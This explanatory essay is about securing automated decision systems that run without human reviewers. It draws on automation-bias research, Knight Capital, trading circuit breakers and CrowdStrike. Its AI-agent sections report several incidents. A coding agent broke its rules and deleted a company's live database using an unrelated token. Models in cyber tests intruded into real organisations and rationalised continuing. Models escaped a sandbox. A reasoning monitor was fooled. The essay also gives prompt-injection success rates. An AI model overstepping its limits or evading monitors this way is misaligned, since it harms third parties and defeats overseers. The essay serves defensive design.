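# Designing automated decision systems that stay secure and resilient with no human reviewer

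## What a human reviewer does, and what is lost without one

An automated decision system uses data to make a decision and then carries it out, with or without machine learning. Banks use such systems to approve loans, insurers to price policies, and welfare agencies to pay or refuse benefits. Software developers increasingly give work to AI agents, which use an AI model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out, for instance by deleting files or sending email. Many of these systems make decisions too often or too fast for a person to review each one. Their designers still have to make them secure and resilient, but without a reviewer who might notice that a case looks odd. Security means resisting deliberate attack or misuse, and resilience means withstanding an attack or fault, keeping essential functions going, and recovering.

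How much the person at the desk contributed is partly an empirical question, and psychologists were studying it decades before modern AI.

### In the loop, on the loop, no human in the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect without approval, but a person watches the system and can intervene. With no human in the loop, decisions take effect without anyone approving them individually, though people may still design, audit or stop the system.

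The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential action; and machine learning, where the person labels data and gives feedback. An official who approves an AI system's decisions today may have all of these jobs at once.

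Approving each case may also not count as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction by the researchers Baum and Laux between a person in the loop, without whom the process produces no output, and a person on the loop, who stands outside the process and can correct its output. On this account, only the second arrangement is oversight in the proper sense, because someone who routinely passes every case is just part of the process. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) draws the practical consequence that a system is more autonomous than its written policy states when approvals are pro forma.

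### Why the reviewer disappears

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to decide 100,000 claims a day with no reviewer. After a claimant fills in a form, the software fetches their income records, applies the eligibility rules, and pays or refuses the claim. If a person had to approve every claim, at five minutes each, the office would need about 8,300 hours of work a day, or more than 1,000 caseworkers on eight-hour shifts. A single caseworker reviewing all the claims in one shift would have less than a third of a second for each.

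Volume and cost remove the reviewer here. The office could hire 1,000 people, but saving their wages was probably a large part of the reason for buying the software. Offices that do keep reviewers tend to ration their time. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that human overseers often work to a tight schedule with many cases to get through, as Hindi (2025) reported in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

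Speed is a different constraint, and spending more money does not relax it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) considered failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, which is too fast for anyone to diagnose them. Bainbridge concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The benefits office has more options than the reactor because a claim can wait a day.

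AI agents have brought the volume problem to individual users. Many agents ask permission before each risky step, and a long session can produce hundreds of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the users had switched on a mode that approves everything. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could not have made an informed choice.

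### What the reviewer did

A caseworker in the old benefits office could see, without a rule for it, that someone whose form shows no income in March and double in April may have been paid late. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes this as discretion, which front-line staff use to handle cases the rules don't cover and sometimes to correct a standard process they decide is wrong. Staff also hear from the people they affect, often immediately and in person. Software gets less of that feedback, and claimants may not bother to give it if they doubt that anything will change.

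The caseworker could also refuse a wrongful order, or report one to an auditor or a journalist. Somebody had to answer for the result and give reasons to the claimant and, on appeal, to a tribunal.

A human reviewer's slowness limits the harm a bad rule can do, though people rarely list it among the reviewer's functions. A caseworker who handles 96 claims a day can apply a bad rule to only 96 claims before going home, while software can apply it to 100,000 by the evening. Colleagues talk and claimants complain, so the caseworker's rule may be dropped within the week.

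Australia's robodebt scheme removed several of these functions at once. Before 2015, as Caetano and colleagues recount, the welfare agency compared its records with tax data to find possible overpayments. Staff then reviewed a subset of the mismatches and gathered more evidence, because the law required the agency to satisfy itself that a debt existed. The new system sent a letter based on the mismatch alone and raised a debt if the recipient did not reply. It assumed that people earn their income evenly over the year, which officials knew was often false, and it removed the step at which staff would have looked at a casual worker's payslips. After a class action, the government agreed to repay more than A$750 million and to cancel more than A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

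Human reviewers are also fallible. The same guide lists fatigue, bias and self-interest among the reasons people make bad decisions, and a machine does not tire and has no self-interest.

### Faults and malice

Things can go wrong in the benefits office through faults or malicious intent. A fault is an unintended defect in hardware, software, data or specification that can cause a wrong decision. For example, the income feed might count a month with five paydays as a pay rise, and the software could then cut off thousands of people. Malicious intent means a person is deliberately trying to make the system do harm, and it can come from three places.

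- Outsiders feed in false data. A gang files 500 claims with forged payslips, and the software pays them, working exactly as its designers intended.
- Attackers take over a component. Someone steals a contractor's password and changes the module that holds claimants' bank details.
- Operators give bad orders. A manager tells the developers to refuse claims from one district in the weeks before an election.

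In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, hoping the system will obey it as an instruction. This belongs to both of the first two, because the text arrives as false data and, if the attack works, the attacker is directing a component.

The source of a problem matters because each source defeats different protections. Unlike a fault, a gang adapts and will keep submitting variations until one goes through. A component that an attacker controls can send false reports to the rest of the system, and an operator may have the authority to switch the protections off.

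For some defences, the source of the problem matters less. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four reasons why an AI agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it has read planted instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. That is sensible when the action itself looks dangerous, as deleting a database does. It would do little about the forged payslips, because paying claims is the software's routine work. A good caseworker might have caught both the deletion and the forgery without knowing the cause.

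### How good the reviewer was

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, which had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plant managers had tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who has only watched for months is also out of practice, and has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

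Bainbridge's deeper objection is that even a fully alert watcher cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The watcher can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate to the task, it is unclear how well that judgement can serve as a check. Bainbridge called the watcher's job "an impossible task". Her objection is more an argument than a finding, and it applies most strongly to a person on the loop, such as a supervisor in the benefits office watching a dashboard of payments per minute.

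A person who looks at each case is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms of it in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In an error of omission, the caseworker pays a forged claim because no warning appeared. In an error of commission, the caseworker refuses an honest claimant because the screen shows a high fraud score. Earlier research that they cite suggests that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate, so improving the software could make its reviewers worse.

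Governments have relied on human review regardless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that require it and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job. Most of the evidence Green assembled suggests that they cannot do it reliably, although in one case staff did catch many of an algorithm's errors. Green also argued that the requirement can do harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security about a poor algorithm and front-line staff get blamed when something goes wrong. One example of the evidence is a 2019 experiment, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions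 it widened the racial disparity in them.

Newer studies mostly agree, but they also show that much depends on the reviewer and the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may explain the difference, or they may have had less reason to defer because they were better at the task, with 77% accuracy in the practice round against 52%. The researchers do not claim to have settled which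 explanation is right.

People can also reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

The most serious challenge to this literature is that some of what researchers call automation bias may be boredom. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the answer and may have been doing the minimum. A caseworker might do better because the claimant is real.

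Expertise did not help much against a deliberate attack. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking of job candidates. With only a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time, and only 2.7% correctly identified an attack. Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly less often than the rest (6.8% against 9.6%), though the groups were small. An alert that interrupted the work raised the noticing rate to 25%. Reviewers struggle here because most of what they see comes from the compromised component.

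### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares human approval with an automated substitute. Until then, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had asked users by default before running risky commands. The publication describes the experiment behind Anthropic's decision to have a classifier (an AI model that decides which actions to allow or block) do the reviewing by default instead.

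A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

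The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would therefore have stopped 943 (89.6%), so on these figures human review adds about half a percentage point to the classifier's rate.

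The 13.6% figure may not hold in other settings. Anthropic sells the product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk, so they resemble the bored crowd workers described above. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start.

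Behaviour outside the laboratory suggests that having a stake in the outcome is not enough to make people review carefully. Claude Code users working on their own projects approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly correct, but a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the requests switched off altogether. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to engage when they can read something and form an opinion about it, although plans may also need changing more often.

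The automated check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment, also from August 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. Some of their failures to block look like reasonable choices. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the blocking rate to about 68%.

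The study is small and has a single author, but the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is probably not noise. Yan's requests were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants were regularly reminded that there was something to catch. The testers in the Anthropic study did not know that a single bad command was coming among dozens of ordinary ones. This is the vigilance problem again, and the benefits office would be closer to the Anthropic study than to Yan's.

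Another result from the same experiment is relevant to a popular compromise, in which software handles the easy cases and refers the doubtful ones to a person. In a second group, an automated reviewer referred all 7 excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

An organisation can measure how effective its own reviewers are. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) notes in a checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and implements it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also proposes planting wrong proposals in the queue, with a block that stops them before they take effect. This is essentially the Anthropic design, applied to staff doing their real work.

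These experiments all measured whether participants noticed errors. None gave a participant an unlawful order or tested whether anyone would report one, so a low catch rate is no evidence that the reviewer's other functions were worthless. Even a caseworker who approves nearly every claim spends five minutes on each, which limits how fast claims are processed, and knows what the office is doing.

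Even a better catch rate would not help much, because caseworkers can read only a small share of the claims. If the benefits office hired ten caseworkers to check claims at random, they would read 960 a day, just under 1% of the total. They would see about five of the gang's 500 forged claims. At Yan's catch rate they would stop three of those, and at Anthropic's they would probably stop one or none.

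## Limits on what the system may do, how much and how fast

The benefits office can decide in advance what each part of its software is able to do, how often, and how long it can go on before something stops it. A caseworker can stop a forged claim only by recognising it, but these fixed limits work even if nobody recognises the problem. They hold whether the cause is a miscounted payday, a stolen password or something nobody has thought of.

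A system that has gone wrong can do at most the harm of its worst single action, multiplied by the number of actions it can take per hour and by the hours before it stops. Designers can often limit each of these without knowing what will fail. Suppose claimants normally make about 200 changes a day to their bank details, and the office caps changes at 300 a day. The thief with the contractor's password can then redirect payments for at most 300 of the 100,000 claimants before the next morning. The same cap would limit the damage from a bug that overwrites account numbers.

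### Eight principles from 1975

Engineers of shared computers wrote down limits of this kind early because strangers were using the same machine. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), these grew out of five that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user system.

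- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal a hole in the protection, so someone has to find it by inspection.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, every time.
- Open design: assume attackers know how the system works, and keep only the keys and passwords secret.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, held by different people or programs.
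- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access the job requires.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone who should be let in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and nobody complains.

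Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. In the benefits office, the module that fetches income records could read them but not alter them. The module that applies the eligibility rules could not send money, and the payment module could pay only the account on file, up to the maximum benefit. An attacker who took over the first module could still misreport people's incomes but could not make a payment.

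Complete mediation requires a check on every route to the money, including the routes that engineers use during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of reusing an earlier check to save time, because a person's authority may have changed since. If the office dismisses a contractor at noon and the software relies on that morning's login until midnight, the contractor keeps access for twelve hours after being dismissed.

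Least privilege depends on complete mediation, because a narrow permission does little to limit a system that can act by a route where nothing checks it. Least privilege became a staple of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity "failed to thrive", according to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012). One likely reason is that a manager can grant narrow permissions one at a time, whereas complete mediation requires knowing every route through a system that keeps growing.

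### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges at high speed, without human involvement. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

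The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

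When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had nothing left to stop it. In response to 212 customer orders, the router sent out millions of its own, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

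Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, which then began to run on them.

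Several of Knight's controls could have capped the loss if Knight had connected them differently. Its checks for erroneous orders came before the router, so nothing checked the orders the router created. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, this was a failure of complete mediation. Knight also had nothing that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It limited the price of each order, but that limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. In any case, the problem was the total, and each order might have looked ordinary on its own.

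The account where the unexplained positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions built up at an even pace, they passed the limit in under a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and lagged when volumes were high.

A simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the disaster, as the SEC noted, but it would have protected against only one cause. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it had responded with changes aimed at that particular problem. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure would not have prevented either mistake, but it would probably have made the deployment mistake far less expensive.

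### The written rules for trading

An SEC rule on risk controls was already in force when Knight made its loss. The SEC had adopted the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), in November 2010. Parts of it had applied since July 2011 and the rest since November 2011.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. The broker's system must reject an order that would take the customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range, either individually or over a short period. Only people the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker must keep the financial limits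 under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer who trades through the broker cannot raise them. Each year the broker reviews the controls, and its chief executive certifies that they comply.

Knight had taken these steps, but only superficially. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

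The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's equivalent, prescribes controls in more detail. Firms must block orders that fall outside a price range or exceed a maximum value or volume, and must limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how many times a strategy has repeated itself, and after a set number of repetitions the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight lacked a control close to this one. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and firms must test their systems once a year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

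The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must therefore be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, which also lets staff shut off one algorithm and leave the others running. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls an effective kill function essential to risk management and orderly markets. However, a kill function cannot reverse a completed trade. If a Knight employee had used one after ten minutes, the firm would still have owned the unwanted shares it had bought by then. Someone also has to decide to use it, so the automatic limits matter more when the system is fast.

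Exchanges have their own limits, called circuit breakers, which US markets introduced after the crash of October 1987. The current US version compares the S&P 500 share index with its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
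| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A separate mechanism for individual stocks sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes.

### What the trading limits have and have not stopped

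Successful limits are hard to count because a rejected order causes no loss to investigate. The best evidence comes from cases where limits partly worked.

During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because its first threshold was then a 10% fall. A smaller mechanism at Chicago's futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The pause was too short for human review, but it seems to have given other traders' software enough time to return with offers to buy.

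In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which later fined the bank, found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order outright. The system displayed 711 warnings about the rest, but the trader could dismiss them without reading them all. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and prices across the Nordic exchanges fell sharply for several minutes. The hard limits worked but were set too loosely, and the warnings were ignored, as Knight's emails had been.

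After that episode European regulators examined firms' controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". FINRA, which oversees US brokers, found similar problems. Its *Market Access* describes firms that had no order limits or capital thresholds for some of the markets they used, and others that had no procedure for approving changes to a limit during the day. Its later *Market Access Rule* adds firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. In Britain, the FCA found that some firms were unclear about who was responsible for their controls, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

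Market-wide breakers have a narrower purpose, which is to give investors time to think. Investors may still go on selling after the pause. The breakers tripped on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, and on two of those days the index still closed more than 9% down. A breaker on the whole index would not have helped Knight's shareholders, because the stray orders were spread over 154 stocks and hardly moved the index.

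### Releasing a change to a few first

Many failures begin with an update, so another way to cap the harm is to limit the update's reach at first. The EU regulation requires trading firms to set limits on a new algorithm's orders, positions and number of exchanges before they launch it. Software engineers call the general practice staged release. They give the change to a small share of users or cases, compare the results with everyone else's, and widen the share only if nothing looks wrong.

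Suppose the benefits office installs an update that wrongly refuses 10% of claims. If the update goes live everywhere and nobody notices the fault for 14 days, 10,000 people a day are wrongly refused, or 140,000 in all. If the update first runs on 2% of claims, 200 people a day are wrongly refused, or at most 400 in all if the office catches the fault within two days.

Most of the difference comes from the smaller share, which accounts for a factor of 50. Faster detection accounts for another factor of seven, which is less certain but plausible for a fault this large. If the office normally refuses 20% of claims, it would expect about 400 refusals among the 2,000 claims in the trial, give or take about 18 by chance. The faulty update would produce about 600, which anyone comparing the two groups would notice on the first day. A fault that wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand would add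 only two refusals a day, which nobody would notice. The trial group also has to resemble the rest. For example, a trial in the first week of the month will miss a fault that appears only in the last week.

A staged release can fail to test anything, as Knight's did. The firm put the new code on its servers a few at a time from 27 July. But the live orders that would reveal the fault did not arrive until the exchange's programme started on 1 August, when the system's behaviour changed all at once.

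CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file of new settings for detecting attacks. The file called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, and computers that loaded the file crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including those of airlines, hospitals and broadcasters. Many machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

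CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent settings files to everyone at once so it could respond quickly to new attacks. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and the crashes had halted the release, about 85,000 machines would have failed.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing settings files in stages as well, and customers can decide when and where to accept them. It also corrected the checker and made the program verify the number of inputs. Staging would also limit the damage from future faults, which the input check doesn't address because it is specific to this one. However, staging leaves customers in the later stages without the newest protection for longer.

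### AI agents and boundaries outside the model

Developers often set an AI agent's limits in written instructions that the model reads before it starts work. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, had such instructions in place on 24 April 2026, when its coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

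An AI agent working for PocketOS was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers had no bookings for people who arrived to collect cars. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported.

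The written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. After the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion is good evidence that the rules did not constrain it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that mechanisms that prevent mistakes are useful, but have little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass them. An instruction to a model has the same limitation, because it may prevent mistakes but the model can still bypass it.

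Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane writes that Railway gave every token full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single environment within one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both may be right, since a token confined to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live database. Least privilege here meant a token that could only change web addresses, so Crane's demand for limits by type of operation is the better reading of the principle.

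Complete mediation failed as well. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the programming interface, which software uses, took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes. This may be the most useful change, because it reduces the harm of the worst single action even when a token grants too much access.

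A larger example comes from Anthropic's own tests, which measure how well its models can attack computer systems by setting them exercises against fictional targets. In four cases between January and July 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three. According to the instructions, the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the test environments.

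Nobody noticed the three cases at the time. Anthropic found them among 141,006 test runs, which it checked only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the intrusions. A fourth case, from January, was discovered in August, and a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, reasoning that the models had believed what they were told. It revised that view in September and now thinks the models were reckless and read the evidence in a biased way, favouring the conclusion that let them carry on. When researchers re-ran parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario it took severely harmful actions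 about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better training seems to have helped, but a limit that fails about 30% of the time is a poor one. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated.

On either reading, the remedy is to block the environment's internet access. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A blocked connection works whether the model is mistaken, reckless or malicious, and the model cannot get past it by persuasion, as it can with some other safeguards. For example, Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the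 environment was simulated.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires outside testers to run such exercises in sealed environments with no internet access by default, and to verify the seal before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. In Anthropic's own tests, a separate classifier blocks the action and ends the task if a model tries to get out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also advised organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

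A boundary outside the model can still fail. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. The boundary is also software, and an attacker or a capable model may find its flaws before its defenders do. This is a practical reason for economy of mechanism, since a small, simple boundary is easier to inspect. It is also why Anthropic now has its models probe each test environment for weaknesses before the real exercise begins.

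### What limits cost

A limit blocks good actions along with bad ones. If a large employer closes and claims jump to 130,000 in a day, a cap of 110,000 leaves 20,000 people waiting just when the office is most needed. The office could set the cap at 200,000, but then a runaway fault could affect twice a normal day's claims before the cap stopped it. The difficulty usually comes from unusual events rather than ordinary variation. With an average of 200 changes to bank details a day, chance alone would almost never produce 300, but a bank merger might produce 5,000, all genuine.

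Staff who often hit a limit will look for ways round it. The EU regulation lets a trading firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Without such a procedure, people tend to raise the limit and forget to lower it, which is why FINRA looks for thresholds that return to their earlier values.

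A limit can also change how people behave as they get close to it. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended it. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt left them unable to. Prices were falling anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the breaker added to the fall. Its two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, though, compared with six between the first two in the American version.

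Anyone who can trigger an automatic stop can use it to disrupt the system. Someone who dislikes the benefits office would not need to break in. Submitting a hundred bogus bank changes each morning would use up the spare capacity under the cap, which could lock out genuine claimants. Anyone who steals the password to the kill switch can stop every payment in the country. This is less harmful than redirecting the payments, since the money is still there, but claimants still go unpaid when their rent is due.

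The office can partly address these problems by setting a separate cap for each source of requests, so that one abuser exhausts only one allowance. It can also copy the trading rule that requires each order to be traceable to an algorithm and a client, and shut off only the part that is misbehaving. It can restrict access to the kill switch as it would any other privilege, and give the software that the switch controls no access to it. How many people should have access depends on what happens after someone presses the switch. If the system stops harmlessly and restarts within minutes, many people can have access. If stopping is dangerous, few people should have it, and designers first have to work out what the system should do once stopped.

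Fixed limits also do not stop anything that stays below them. The gang's 500 forged claims would pass every cap described here, because they make up half a percent of a day's work, are for ordinary amounts, and each go to a different account. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop the office's normal work.

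## Inputs from people who want to deceive the system

A gang that submits forged payslips to an unreviewed system learns from each payment or refusal what to change next. A caseworker might remember a payslip from last week, and a colleague might judge it differently, but the software usually gives the same answer to the same claim, so a forgery that works once will probably work hundreds of times.

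Jisc, which runs the network that connects British universities, warns in *Thinking about automation* that attackers can automate the search for inputs that fool a system. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes another method, in which the attacker trains a copy of the system on its answers and then looks for weak points in the copy. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the original too, and the original's owner never sees most of the failed attempts because they are made on the copy.

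Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of the model Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Still, an attacker who can easily make a hundred attempts is more likely to succeed than fail.

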